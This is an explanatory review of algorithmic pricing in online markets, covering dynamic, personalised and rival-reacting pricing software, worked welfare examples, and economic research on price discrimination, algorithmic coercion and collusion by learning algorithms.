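# How algorithmic pricing affects consumers, sellers and competition in online markets

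## How algorithms set prices and how gains and losses are measured

In algorithmic pricing, software uses data to set prices without a person deciding each one. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, divide every such system into the data that goes in, the rules that turn the data into a price, and the price that comes out, which can differ over time, between customers and between products. Airlines have priced seats this way for decades. Cheaper data and software have since spread the practice to hotels, ride-hailing, rented flats, petrol stations and small shops on Amazon. More than 60 companies offer algorithmic pricing services in Canada, according to *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau.

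Pricing algorithms appeal to sellers partly because changing prices by hand costs money. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of gift shops in zoos and museums that changed its prices only twice a year, largely because deciding on new prices and printing new tags took so much labour. An online seller has no tags to print, and with pricing software it doesn't need anyone to decide on new prices. The effect on buyers depends largely on what the software reacts to.

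### Reacting to rivals, dynamic pricing and personalised pricing

Some software reads competitors' prices and adjusts the seller's own price in response. Amazon gives its professional sellers a free tool for this. The seller chooses the products, sets a minimum and optionally a maximum price, and picks a rule, such as pricing below, at or slightly above the current "Featured Offer", as described in Amazon's guide. The Featured Offer, which economists usually call the Buy Box, is the offer behind the main purchase buttons on a product page, and it receives most of the sales. Suppose a seller of phone chargers sets the tool to stay ten cents below the Buy Box price but never go under $12. If a rival cuts its charger from $15 to $14, the tool automatically lowers the seller's price to $13.90, usually in less than 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*.

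Dynamic pricing means prices that change over time with demand, supply or stock and are the same for everyone at a given moment. The software uses data on bookings, remaining capacity and the time left before a flight or hotel stay, and sometimes on the weather or local events. In ride-hailing, dynamic pricing is called surge pricing. When riders in a small area outnumber the available drivers, Uber raises fares there, which draws drivers in and leads some riders to wait. Uber says the surge depends on market conditions, "not a rider's personal information or identity". Two people a few streets apart can still see different fares because the surge is calculated separately for small areas.

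Personalised pricing means charging customers different prices for the same thing based on data about them, such as their location, browsing or past purchases. In March 2026 subscribers to the Washington Post found this line at the foot of their renewal emails: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The newspaper did not explain which data. A marketing professor interviewed for Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Is Using Reader Data to Set Subscription Prices* (2026), who had no inside knowledge of the system, said the likely candidates were the reader's device, house prices near the reader's internet address, and how many articles the reader opens. A class action against the Post cites a subscriber whose renewal price rose from $170 to $260, Courthouse News reported. Those figures are one reader's old and new prices; evidence of personalisation would also require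 the prices that other readers saw for the same subscription.

The Post printed the notice because of a New York law in force since 10 November 2025. The law covers prices based on an individual's data but not those based on demand, supply or inventory, a distinction that the law firm Duane Morris (2026) stresses in its advice to businesses. Location is hard to classify because a pickup point is information about the customer but also determines how many drivers are nearby. The law exempts some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

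Usage is looser outside the law. Journalists and campaigners often say "surveillance pricing", which Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats as a less friendly name for personalised pricing. The Competition Bureau counts rivals' prices among the inputs to dynamic pricing, and acknowledges that a firm may feed its software both market and customer data, so the categories can overlap. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a stricter definition. Its *dynamic pricing* (2025) limits the term to rapid, frequent price changes in response to demand, which excludes Ticketmaster's much-criticised sale of tickets for the band Oasis. Ticketmaster released some standing tickets at one price and, once those sold out, the rest at a much higher one, without adjusting prices to demand during the sale.

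Reacting to rivals' prices is worth distinguishing from dynamic pricing, even though both make prices fluctuate. Economists largely agree that software which follows demand or costs can make a market more efficient, according to *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article from the American think tank Brookings. But when a seller's price depends automatically on a rival's, the rival's incentive to cut prices changes too.

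### Fixed rules and learning algorithms

A repricer is software that changes a seller's price by a fixed rule when rivals' prices change. The rule doesn't change until a person edits it, even if it performs badly. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that used a simplified version of a commercial repricer's control panel. The user sets a starting price, then one instruction for when the seller holds the Buy Box and another for when it does not. Each instruction can keep the price, set a fixed one, move it up or down by some amount, or tie it to the rival's price. A last setting determines what happens when the price reaches its upper or lower limit. Even with only nine possible prices, these settings allow 67,068 strategies that differ in behaviour.

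A learning algorithm finds its pricing rule by trial and error. It charges a price, records the profit, updates its estimate of how well that price works in that situation, and chooses again. At first it tries many prices more or less at random, but later it mostly repeats those that have earned the most profit. The programmer specifies the goal, typically profit, but not the pricing rule, so the seller may be unable to explain a given price.

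Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are a newer option. A seller can give a model the price history and ask for the next price. In the simulated markets of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models that had not been trained for pricing earned high profits against standard learning algorithms, whose early prices were still heavily random.

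Much of the academic work on competition is about learning algorithms, but Hillenbrand and colleagues note that fixed-rule tools remain far more common in e-commerce. A result about one kind of software may not apply to the other.

### Who gains: a worked example

Suppose a shop sells one model of headphones, and each pair costs it $40 to supply. Four people are interested. Ana would pay at most $200, Ben $120, Cara $100 and Dev $60. Each person buys if the price is no higher than their maximum, which is called their willingness to pay.

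If the shop must charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is $100, at which Ana, Ben and Cara buy. The markup, the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, is $60, so profit is $180. (At $120 the shop would sell two pairs and make $160; at $60 it would sell four and make $80.) Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, added up over buyers. Ana gains $100, Ben gains $20 and Cara gains nothing because she pays exactly her limit, so consumer surplus is $120. Total welfare adds consumer surplus to the profits of everyone on the selling side, including any platform and suppliers. In this example the shop's profit is the only one, so total welfare is $300.

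Dev doesn't buy the headphones, although he values them at $20 more than they cost to supply. That $20 is a deadweight loss, which is economists' term for the value lost when a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen.

The table compares that outcome with three others.

| Pricing | Pairs sold | Average price paid | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
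| One price of $100 for all | 3 | $100 | $120 | $180 | $300 |
| $200 for Ana, $100 for the rest | 3 | $133 | $20 | $280 | $300 |
| Each person pays their maximum | 4 | $120 | $0 | $320 | $320 |
| Two identical shops compete down to cost | 4 | $40 | $320 | $0 | $320 |

When the shop identifies Ana as a big spender and charges her $200, the average price rises by a third but total welfare stays the same. The extra $100 goes from Ana to the shop, and the same three people own headphones. Because a price is a transfer between buyer and seller, total welfare changes only when the set of sales, or the cost of making them, changes. A higher average price therefore need not mean lower total welfare, and the two can even rise together. When each person pays their maximum, the average price is $120 rather than $100, but Dev now buys, which raises total welfare by $20.

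That same case is the standard example of why outcomes shouldn't be judged by total welfare alone. Total welfare is as high as it can be, but consumers have lost all $120 of their surplus. Marty and Warin (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a monopolist with perfect knowledge of its customers serves everyone who values the product above cost and keeps virtually all the benefit. Real sellers have only rough estimates of willingness to pay, and with rough estimates consumers as a group can gain or lose.

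A sum over all buyers also hides differences between them. If the shop kept the $100 price and offered Dev a student price of $55, he would gain $5 and nobody would lose. If it also charged Ana $200, Dev would still gain $5, but consumers as a group would lose $95. Researchers therefore often report results by consumer segment, a group of customers who share a trait such as income, location or price sensitivity.

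### Higher than what?

Any claim that software raised prices or harmed buyers needs a counterfactual, a situation to compare with the actual one. For personalised and surge pricing, the usual counterfactual is uniform pricing, where all customers face the same price. That price has to be the one the seller would actually choose, which is $100 in the example. Using $60 as the baseline would greatly overstate the harm of personalisation.

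The CMA applies this baseline to dynamic pricing. Travellers who can move to a cheaper flight may gain from variable prices. Fans of a one-off concert mostly have no alternative date, so variable prices are more likely to raise the seller's revenue with little benefit to fans. In ride-hailing, a higher fare may also bring out drivers who would have stayed at home under a uniform fare.

Measuring the effects of software that reacts to rivals requires another baseline, the competitive benchmark. This benchmark, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash outcome, is the set of prices that arise when each firm maximises its own profit and all firms set prices at the same time. If two identical shops sell identical headphones, each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls to the $40 cost. When products differ, some customers stay with their favourite even if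 it costs more, so the benchmark price includes a markup over cost.

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep prices above this benchmark without any agreement, because each expects that if it cut its price, the others would cut theirs and wipe out its gain. At the extreme, the firms maximise their joint profit by pricing as if they were one company.

Prices above the benchmark do not prove collusion. In a hypothetical example from Brookings, two retailers would each charge $15 under ordinary competition. One installs software that always immediately undercuts the other by $3. The slower retailer knows that cutting its price will gain it nothing, because the software will restore the gap, so it chooses the price that works best for it when its rival is always $3 cheaper. That might be $20, which puts the faster retailer at $17. Every buyer then pays more than $15, although the retailers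 have not colluded and the one with the software looks like the aggressive competitor.

### Market concentration

Pricing software may also affect how many sellers survive. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, and its usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a short explainer from the American antitrust enforcer, takes a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

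30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and one with many small, equal firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the index rises when firms disappear or when the remaining ones become more unequal. American agencies generally treat markets scoring 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

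The index contains no prices, so it cannot by itself show whether buyers are paying more. It is also unclear whether algorithmic pricing should raise or lower the index. The Competition Bureau says algorithmic pricing could help new businesses that enter with inventive pricing, but it also sees a risk that an established firm could offer below-cost prices only to the customers most likely to switch to a new competitor. This is a far cheaper way to drive the competitor out than cutting prices for everyone.

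### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use economic models to work out what profit-seeking sellers would do under stated assumptions. In simulations, they run pricing programs against one another in an artificial market. They know the competitive benchmark exactly because they set the demand and costs themselves. Neither method can show how often real markets resemble the assumed one.

In a randomised price test, a firm shows different prices to randomly chosen customers, so differences in what they buy, beyond chance variation, come from the price. These tests provide convincing evidence about the firm that ran them, but much less about how its rivals would respond. A structural model fits equations for demand and firm behaviour to real data and then simulates a situation that nobody observed, such as the same city's rides at a uniform fare, so its results depend on those equations.

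Other researchers work from outside the firm. Some collect prices from retailers' websites, as often as every hour, to see how quickly each seller changes its prices and whether it follows a rival, though these records usually don't show the seller's costs or sales. Adoption studies compare sellers before and after they start using pricing software with sellers that don't use it. Because sellers choose when to adopt the software, the comparison rarely isolates its effect. Audits look for personalised prices by requesting the same product from different places, devices or accounts. In 2015, ProPublica reporters used this method and found that the Princeton Review was charging more for the same test-preparation package in areas with larger Asian populations, according to Washingtonian.

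## What theory says about personalised prices

Personalised prices can help or hurt consumers as a group, depending on the market and on how much the seller knows. The reasons are easiest to see with a monopolist that has no costs.

### Four buyers, then six

Four people want a product. Two would pay up to $10 and two would pay up to $4. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it chooses $10, sells two units and earns $20, because selling to all four at $4 would bring in only $16. Both buyers pay their limit, so consumer surplus is zero, and the other two people buy nothing.

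Now suppose the seller can use its data to identify one of the $10 buyers but can't tell the other three people apart. It still charges that buyer $10. From the other three, it would earn $10 by charging $10 and $12 by charging $4, so it charges them $4. Profit rises to $22, all four people buy, and the other $10 buyer gets $6 of consumer surplus. Both sides gain from the data. But if the seller learns everyone's limit, it charges each person exactly that. Profit rises to $28 and consumer surplus falls back to zero.

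As the data improves, consumer surplus rises from $0 to $6, then falls back to $0. Estimates from ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website, also show consumer surplus both rising and falling as the amount of data increases.

If two more $4 buyers join the market, making six people, a price of $4 earns $24 and a price of $10 still earns $20, so the uniform price falls to $4. Everyone buys, and the two $10 buyers keep $6 each. With full personalisation, the seller takes all $12 and gains no new buyers. Partial data can do more harm than full data. If the seller can identify only two of the $4 buyers, the other four people are the same as the original market, and the seller charges them $10. The two $4 buyers in that group stop buying, and total welfare drops from $36 to $28.

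| Market | What the seller knows | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buyers | Nothing (one price of $10) | 2 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Four buyers | Who one of the $10 buyers is | 4 | $22 | $6 | $28 |
| Four buyers | Everyone's limit | 4 | $28 | $0 | $28 |
| Six buyers | Nothing (one price of $4) | 6 | $24 | $12 | $36 |
| Six buyers | Who two of the $4 buyers are | 4 | $28 | $0 | $28 |
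| Six buyers | Everyone's limit | 6 | $36 | $0 | $36 |

The effect of personalisation depends heavily on the price the seller would otherwise charge everyone. If that price is too high for some people, the seller can use data to offer them a lower one at which they will buy. If everyone would already buy at the uniform price, personalisation can only reduce consumer surplus.

### Every possible split of the surplus

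*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows which combinations of profit and consumer surplus a seller can produce by dividing a market into segments. Any combination is possible if it meets three conditions: consumer surplus isn't negative, profit is at least what the seller could earn by charging everyone the same price, and the two together don't exceed the surplus from selling to everyone who values the product above its cost. On a graph of profit against consumer surplus, these combinations form a triangle.

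In the four-buyer market, the uniform price earns $20 and the two sides can share at most $28. The corners of the triangle are therefore a profit of $20 with no consumer surplus, a profit of $28 with no consumer surplus (the seller's corner), and a profit of $20 with a consumer surplus of $8 (the consumers' corner). Uniform pricing is at the first corner, the worst for both sides, and full knowledge is at the seller's corner. The split that gave consumers $6 is three quarters of the way along the edge from the seller's corner to the consumers' corner. In the six-buyer market, uniform pricing is already at the consumers' corner, so no segmentation of those six people can give them more than $12.

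Four people are too few to reach the $8 corner exactly, but twelve are enough. Suppose six buyers would pay up to $10 and six up to $4, and one group contains four of the $10 buyers and all the $4 buyers. Either price earns $40 from that group, so the seller is willing to charge it $4. The other two buyers pay $10. The seller earns $60, the same as it would without data by charging everyone $10, and consumers get $24 of surplus.

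The same method works with more varied buyers. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, equal numbers of people value a product at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the uniform price is 3. If they are divided into three groups with prices of 1, 2 and 3, everyone buys the product, profit stays the same and consumer surplus doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 per person.

A seller that chose its own segments would choose them to maximise its profit, leaving buyers with no surplus. Bergemann and colleagues therefore imagine an internet company that holds the data and decides how much to release to sellers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even this company would have to let sellers charge different prices to people who value the product equally. In the twelve-buyer market, four of the buyers who value the product at $10 pay $4 and two pay $10, so those two would gain by disguising themselves as buyers who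 are charged less.

### Customers who switch groups

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, study a market in which customers can freely disguise themselves to join any segment, and the seller then sets a price for each segment. In a version of the four-buyer market that is 100 times larger, 100 of the $10 buyers start in a group that pays $10, and the other 100 share a $4 price with all 200 of the $4 buyers. People in the expensive group start moving to the cheap one. After 33 have moved, one more would make $10 the more profitable price in the cheap group too, so nobody else gains by moving. Profit has by then fallen to about $2,000, which is what a uniform price would earn.

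Kuang and colleagues prove that this holds generally in large markets. When no customer can gain by switching, profit equals the uniform-price profit and nobody pays more than the uniform price. Their example is the games shop Steam, which charges different prices in different regions. Customers can use a virtual private network, which hides their location, to get the prices meant for poorer countries. But the assumption that customers can switch freely is extreme, because an income or a long purchase history is much harder to disguise than an internet address.

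Hiding each buyer's willingness to pay may not protect buyers if someone else controls the data. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) models a platform that publishes a signal about its buyers, which must reveal nothing about any one buyer's willingness to pay. Every split of surplus that was possible without this rule remains possible under it, including the one in which the seller takes everything.

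### The output test

Charging customers different prices can raise total welfare only if total output rises, so economists can quickly rule out a welfare gain if the seller did not sell more. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, credit Hal Varian with the general proof, published in 1985.

An example with two towns shows why. At price p, a seller with no costs sells 10 − p units in the first town and 6 − p in the second. Its most profitable single price is $4, and it then sells six units in the first town and two in the second. If it can set a different price in each town, it sells five units at $5 in the first and three at $3 in the second.

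| | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus, first town | Consumer surplus, second town | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $4 | 8 | $32 | $18 | $2 | $52 |
| $5 and $3 | 8 | $34 | $12.50 | $4.50 | $51 |

Output stays at eight units, but one unit has moved from a buyer in the first town who valued it at more than $4 to a buyer in the second who values it at less. Aguirre and colleagues call this the misallocation effect. Different prices always cause some misallocation when demand varies smoothly with price, and only extra sales can make up for it. Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that output never changes when demand is a straight line and both markets buy at the uniform price. In that case, total welfare always falls.

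Charging different prices in two markets can raise total welfare only if it raises output, but higher output doesn't guarantee a gain. Aguirre and colleagues discuss markets with a constant elasticity of demand, where a 1 per cent price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage. Separate prices raise output in such markets, yet total welfare still falls if the two markets' elasticities differ by no more than one. A gain is more likely when the price cut brings many new buyers into one market and the price rise drives few away in the other.

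The test also doesn't show who gets the gain. In the four-buyer market, output doubles and total welfare rises by $8 whether the seller has partial or full knowledge, but consumers get $6 of that gain under partial knowledge and none under full knowledge. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) presents a method that uses the prices and sales an outsider might observe. Assuming the seller set the most profitable price in each segment, it finds every change in consumer surplus that could fit the data. If all of these changes are losses, consumers lost. If they include both gains and losses, we can't tell from the data whether consumers gained or lost.

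Another difficulty for regulators is that they rarely know how much data a firm already has. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, look for markets in which more data always hurts or always helps, however much the seller already has. In their model the seller can never learn exactly the most a person would pay, because people who look identical in the data still differ. They find a broad family of markets, including those with straight-line demand, as in the two towns example, in which every improvement in the data lowers both consumer surplus and total welfare.

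Such guarantees exist only if the best price for one group would still attract some buyers from the others. The $10 and $4 buyers don't meet this condition, because nobody in the second group would pay $10. Farboodi and colleagues find that when data can reveal almost exactly the most each person would pay, more data is neither always good nor always bad.

### Rivals that bid for each customer

All of this assumes that customers can't buy from another seller. The classic model with competition, published by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives in 1988, gives much better results for buyers. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) starts from this model.

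Suppose two sellers offer running shoes. Shoppers' tastes are spread evenly, from those who value the first seller's pair $100 more than the second's to those who value it $100 less. If each seller must charge everyone the same price, both charge $100 above cost. If both sellers know everyone's tastes, they compete for each shopper separately. To win a shopper who values the first pair $60 more, the second seller will cut its price to cost, so the first can charge at most $60 above cost. Only shoppers with the strongest preferences still pay a $100 markup, and the average markup falls to $50.

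Everyone buys the same shoes as before, so total welfare doesn't change. Half of the sellers' profit has gone to shoppers. Both sellers would prefer uniform pricing, but Rhodes and Zhou point out that if personalising costs nothing and firms choose their methods and prices at the same time, all of them will personalise.

The finding that nobody pays more depends on tastes being evenly spread. If most shoppers are nearly indifferent between the two pairs, sellers compete hard for them even with a single price, which pushes the uniform markup below $100. The shoppers who most strongly prefer one pair then pay more under personalised pricing. They aren't necessarily the richest, because someone who would pay a lot for either pair could easily switch to the other seller and so gets a low price.

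### How much of the market buys

Rhodes and Zhou find that the effect of personalised pricing depends on how many people would buy under uniform pricing. If everyone would, personalised pricing lowers profits and raises consumer surplus, given fairly standard assumptions about tastes. If uniform prices would keep enough people from buying, personalised pricing benefits firms and harms consumers as a group.

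The reversal has two causes. When costs rise, competing firms that charge uniform prices absorb part of the increase, but personalised prices for shoppers with two acceptable options rise by the full amount. High costs also leave some shoppers with only one product they value above its cost. The seller of that product is effectively a monopolist for these shoppers and charges them the most they would pay.

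Personalised prices can make consumers worse off even when most of them would buy under uniform pricing. In simulations with two firms, Rhodes and Zhou find that consumers start to lose once uniform pricing leaves out about 18, 24 or 29 per cent of them, depending on which of three common distributions describes their valuations. Firms start to gain earlier, at about 11, 15 and 18 per cent respectively. Between those thresholds both sides gain, because personalised prices bring in new buyers. With a fourth distribution, the exponential, consumers lose as soon as anyone is left out. The thresholds are therefore a rough guide at best, and applying them would require knowing what share of potential customers a real market fails to reach.

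Consumers generally fare better under personalised pricing when more firms compete. In one set of simulations, they lose with up to six firms and gain with seven or more, while under another distribution three firms are enough for them to gain. In the longer run, personalised pricing may also affect how many firms enter. A new firm that personalises its prices earns exactly the value it adds for customers, so in the model the number of entrants is the best one for society. Consumers then do better than under uniform pricing if competition between entrants drives profits to zero. If the market has room for only one firm, they can still do worse.

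Competition also can't protect people who never compare prices. Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, studies two sellers of an identical product, each with some captive customers who buy from it out of habit. If the sellers can tell these customers from those who compare prices, they charge the captives the monopoly price and everyone else a price equal to cost. Earlier work that Tekdir builds on shows that separating the two groups harms consumers overall when the sellers have similar numbers of captives, but can help them when one seller has far more. Without the data to separate them, that seller often charges everybody the monopoly price instead of competing for the customers who compare.

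Tekdir adds that, for any given level of industry profit, complete separation is the worst outcome for consumers. Near the monopoly price, buyers pay more and also buy less, so each extra dollar of profit costs them more than a dollar. Low prices for buyers who compare prices don't fully make up for this loss.

### Sharing data and withholding it

Some firms often have more data than their rivals. Amazon, for example, knows far more about shoppers than the small retailers that sell alongside it. Rhodes and Zhou find that when most people buy anyway, consumers do worst if only some firms can personalise prices. An informed firm can win customers who would have preferred a rival's product, so more people end up with a product that suits them less. Forcing the informed firm to share its data, or banning it from personalising prices, can then help consumers. When costs are high and few people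 buy, sharing data makes consumers worse off, because each firm is close to being a monopolist.

A marketplace may also sell data to its sellers. Amazon already lets some brands offer discounts of 10 to 50 per cent to chosen groups, such as repeat buyers. Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, model a marketplace with two sellers and show that strong demand for such a service doesn't prove that it is useful. If the marketplace collects everyone's data, a seller may pay for access even when personalisation lowers both sellers' revenue, because it would do worse as the only seller without data.

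That threat disappears if customers can refuse to share their data and still buy anonymously. They would lose some privacy by revealing data to a single informed seller, which can't credibly promise a discount in return, so nobody does it. The marketplace can then profit from the service only if it doesn't lower the sellers' revenue when both use it. But customers can still lose, because the sellers may raise the anonymous price if everyone was already buying. Liu and colleagues propose capping that price at its level without data, which would guarantee each customer a deal at least as good as before.

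Finer control over disclosure could benefit customers more. Rhodes and Zhou describe a 2023 model by Ali, Lewis and Vasserman in which customers decide separately what to reveal to each firm. Those with weak preferences reveal them to every firm. Those who strongly prefer one firm reveal their tastes only to its rivals, which then offer them low prices. Every customer is better off than under uniform pricing. In Liu and colleagues' model, customers can only accept or refuse the marketplace's use of their data as a whole.

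### When rivals use the same software

Even sellers with separate data may draw similar conclusions from it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two competing sellers and varies how similar their algorithms are. When the algorithms are more similar, the sellers set the same price more often. This lowers consumer welfare, because buyers do better on average when the two offers differ.

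Pricing algorithms can become alike, most obviously when rivals buy them from the same supplier. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) examines a developer that sells pricing software to two competing firms. The software lets them vary prices with demand, either over time or between consumer segments, so the model covers both dynamic and personalised pricing. The developer wants to sell software rather than the firms' products, and Harrington asks how this affects the software's design.

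The developer keeps the average price where it would otherwise have been but makes prices follow demand more closely. It does not raise prices across the board because that would also benefit a firm that refused to buy the software, which could undercut its high-priced rival. A firm that writes its own software limits price rises when demand is strong, for fear of losing customers to its rival. The developer's software responds to changes in demand as a monopolist would, although its average price is lower than a monopolist's.

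In Harrington's numerical example, the average price is about 79 under either design, but prices range from about 64 to 92 with in-house software and from about 54 to 104 with the developer's software. Both designs sell the same total quantity, so by the logic of the output test, consumers are worse off with the developer's software because its prices are more widely spread. The loss can be small. In this example, Harrington's equations imply that consumer surplus is about 0.7 per cent lower than with in-house software.

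The difference in profit between the two designs grows as the rival products become more alike. Close substitutes normally force prices towards cost regardless of demand, but the developer's software still responds to demand as much as before.

These results apply when demand varies a lot. When demand is nearly constant, at most one firm buys the software, and average prices do rise, because the firm that buys it commits to a higher price and its rival follows. Harrington's model also excludes fees based on the firms' profits and software that checks whether the rival has bought it. Either feature could let the developer steer both firms towards the monopoly price.

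## What theory and simulations say about algorithms that react to rivals

Pricing software can raise rivals' prices even if they don't buy it from the same supplier. It can be enough for one firm's software to react quickly to the other firm's price, as in the earlier example of the two $15 retailers. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models how this works when firms never punish each other for price cuts.

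### A fast firm and a slow one

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to supply. Each firm's sales depend on both prices:

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If the firms set prices at the same time, each treats the other's price as fixed, and its most profitable price is $3 plus a quarter of its rival's. The only pair of prices that neither firm wants to change is $4 each, which is the competitive benchmark for this market. At those prices, each firm sells eight units and earns $32.

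Both would earn more at $6, the price that maximises their joint profit. Each would sell six units and earn $36. But a firm that cuts its price to $4.50 while the other stays at $6 earns $40.50 and leaves its rival with $27. If the firms care only about today's profit, they won't keep their prices at $6.

Now suppose one firm changes its price once a week, while the other's software responds within minutes by setting the most profitable price. If the slow firm raises its price by $1, the software raises the fast firm's price by 25 cents, so the slow firm loses fewer customers than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed. The slow firm therefore charges about $4.29 and the fast one about $4.07. Profits rise to $32.14 for the slow firm and $33.15 for the fast one. The fast firm always charges less, a pattern Brown and MacKay also found among large online retailers.

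In Brown and MacKay's model, both firms prefer changing prices at different frequencies to setting them at the same time, so they choose different frequencies when they can. If both use software that reacts to the other's price, even simple rules can sustain the price that maximizes their joint profit. Prices in the model can't stay at the competitive benchmark once any firm's price depends on a rival's.

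Badly matched pricing rules can also raise prices by accident. On Amazon, one bookseller always set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival always set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until a book about flies was priced at nearly $24 million.

### Coercion by one firm

The slow firm in the example gains only 14 cents, and buyers lose little. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) find that the effects can be much larger if the fast firm also commits to a rule and leaves it in place. The slow firm in their model cares only about its current profit, which rules out ordinary collusion.

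When their model is applied to the two firms above, the fast firm's rule is to charge $5.79 as long as the slow firm charges $6.37, and otherwise to switch at once to the most profitable reply. The slow firm earns $32.14 by charging $6.37. At any other price it is back in the earlier situation, where it can earn at most that much, so it gains nothing by cutting its price. The fast firm earns $39.33, more than the $36 it would get from full collusion.

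The rule works only if the fast firm sticks to it. Once the slow firm charges $6.37, the fast firm could earn about $42.20 by dropping its price to $4.59, but then the slow firm would have no reason to keep its price high. If nobody edits the fast firm's pricing software for months, the software keeps applying the rule and the firm doesn't make that cut.

Buyers can be worse off than under full collusion because the fast firm ignores its rival's profit. It pushes the rival's price above $6 so that more customers switch to its own product.

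The slow firm doesn't need to know that the software exists. Brown and MacKay also model a firm that tries slightly different prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. Suppose the fast firm always charges 9 per cent less than the slow firm. When the slow firm tests a $1 price cut, its rival's price falls too, so it sells only about 1.1 extra units instead of the two it would sell if the rival's price stayed the same. This makes its customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the slow firm ends up charging $5.50 and the fast firm $5.

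The table compares these outcomes. The fast firm reacts instantly in the three middle rows.

| How the firms set prices | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 | $64.00 |
| Fast firm makes its most profitable reply | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 | $61.21 |
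| Fast firm always charges 9 per cent less | $5.50 | $5.00 | $33.00 | $37.50 | $45.75 |
| Coercion | $6.37 | $5.79 | $32.14 | $39.33 | $35.27 |
| Joint profit maximisation | $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |

In this example, the rule that always undercuts the slow firm costs buyers more than a quarter of their surplus.

The coercion row shows an extreme case, in which the fast firm reacts instantly and its rule never changes. Brown and MacKay measure speed by how much of the time between the slow firm's price changes the fast firm's reply is in force. If one firm can change its price every 15 minutes and the other every hour, the reply is in force three quarters of the time. In their main example, where the rule is permanent, the fast firm earns more than its share of collusive profits once its reply is in force more than about half the time. The slow firm's price exceeds the collusive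 price only when the reply is in force more than about 80 per cent of the time.

The effect weakens only gradually as the number of competitors grows. With one fast firm and ten slow ones, prices in the extreme case are still 18 per cent above the competitive benchmark. But the model assumes the difference in speed. If the slow firms bought equally fast software, the fast firm could no longer change its price first, and the remaining effect, from commitment alone, would raise prices far less.

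### High prices without threats

The coercion rule contains a threat, since the fast firm cuts its price if the slow firm disobeys. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regulator's ban on software that contains threats wouldn't always be enough.

In their model, one seller uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. This is a common standard for a sensible algorithm. The second seller then looks for the prices that earn it the most.

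Suppose one customer arrives each day and buys from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no more than $10. The product costs nothing to supply. If the second seller always charged the same price, the learning algorithm would find a price just below it and take every sale. So the second seller charges $4.80 on half the days, chosen at random, and $10 on the others. The algorithm can charge $4.79 and sell every day, or charge $9.99 and sell on about half the days. It settles on $9.99, which earns about $5 a day on average instead of $4.79. The customer then pays about $7.40 on average, although competition would normally push the price towards zero.

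The second seller makes no threats, because its prices don't depend on anything the first seller does. Both sellers profit, so neither has a strong reason to change its software. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that buyers pay at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly price whenever the first seller's algorithm meets the no-regret standard and the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The fraction they can prove is small, but their calculations suggest that the true figure is about 74 per cent or more.

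The result depends on the two sellers behaving differently. If both use certain common no-regret algorithms in this simple market, prices converge to the competitive level.

### How Q-learning works

Learning algorithms might also discover collusion by themselves. Most research on this uses Q-learning, a method from 1989 that keeps its profit estimates in a table. The best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had two Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market.

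Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so its table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and in future, from charging a given price after a given pair of previous prices. In that total, a dollar of profit in the next period counts as 95 cents today.

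In every period, the program finds the row for the current situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to gain experience. It then observes its profit and the new situation, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

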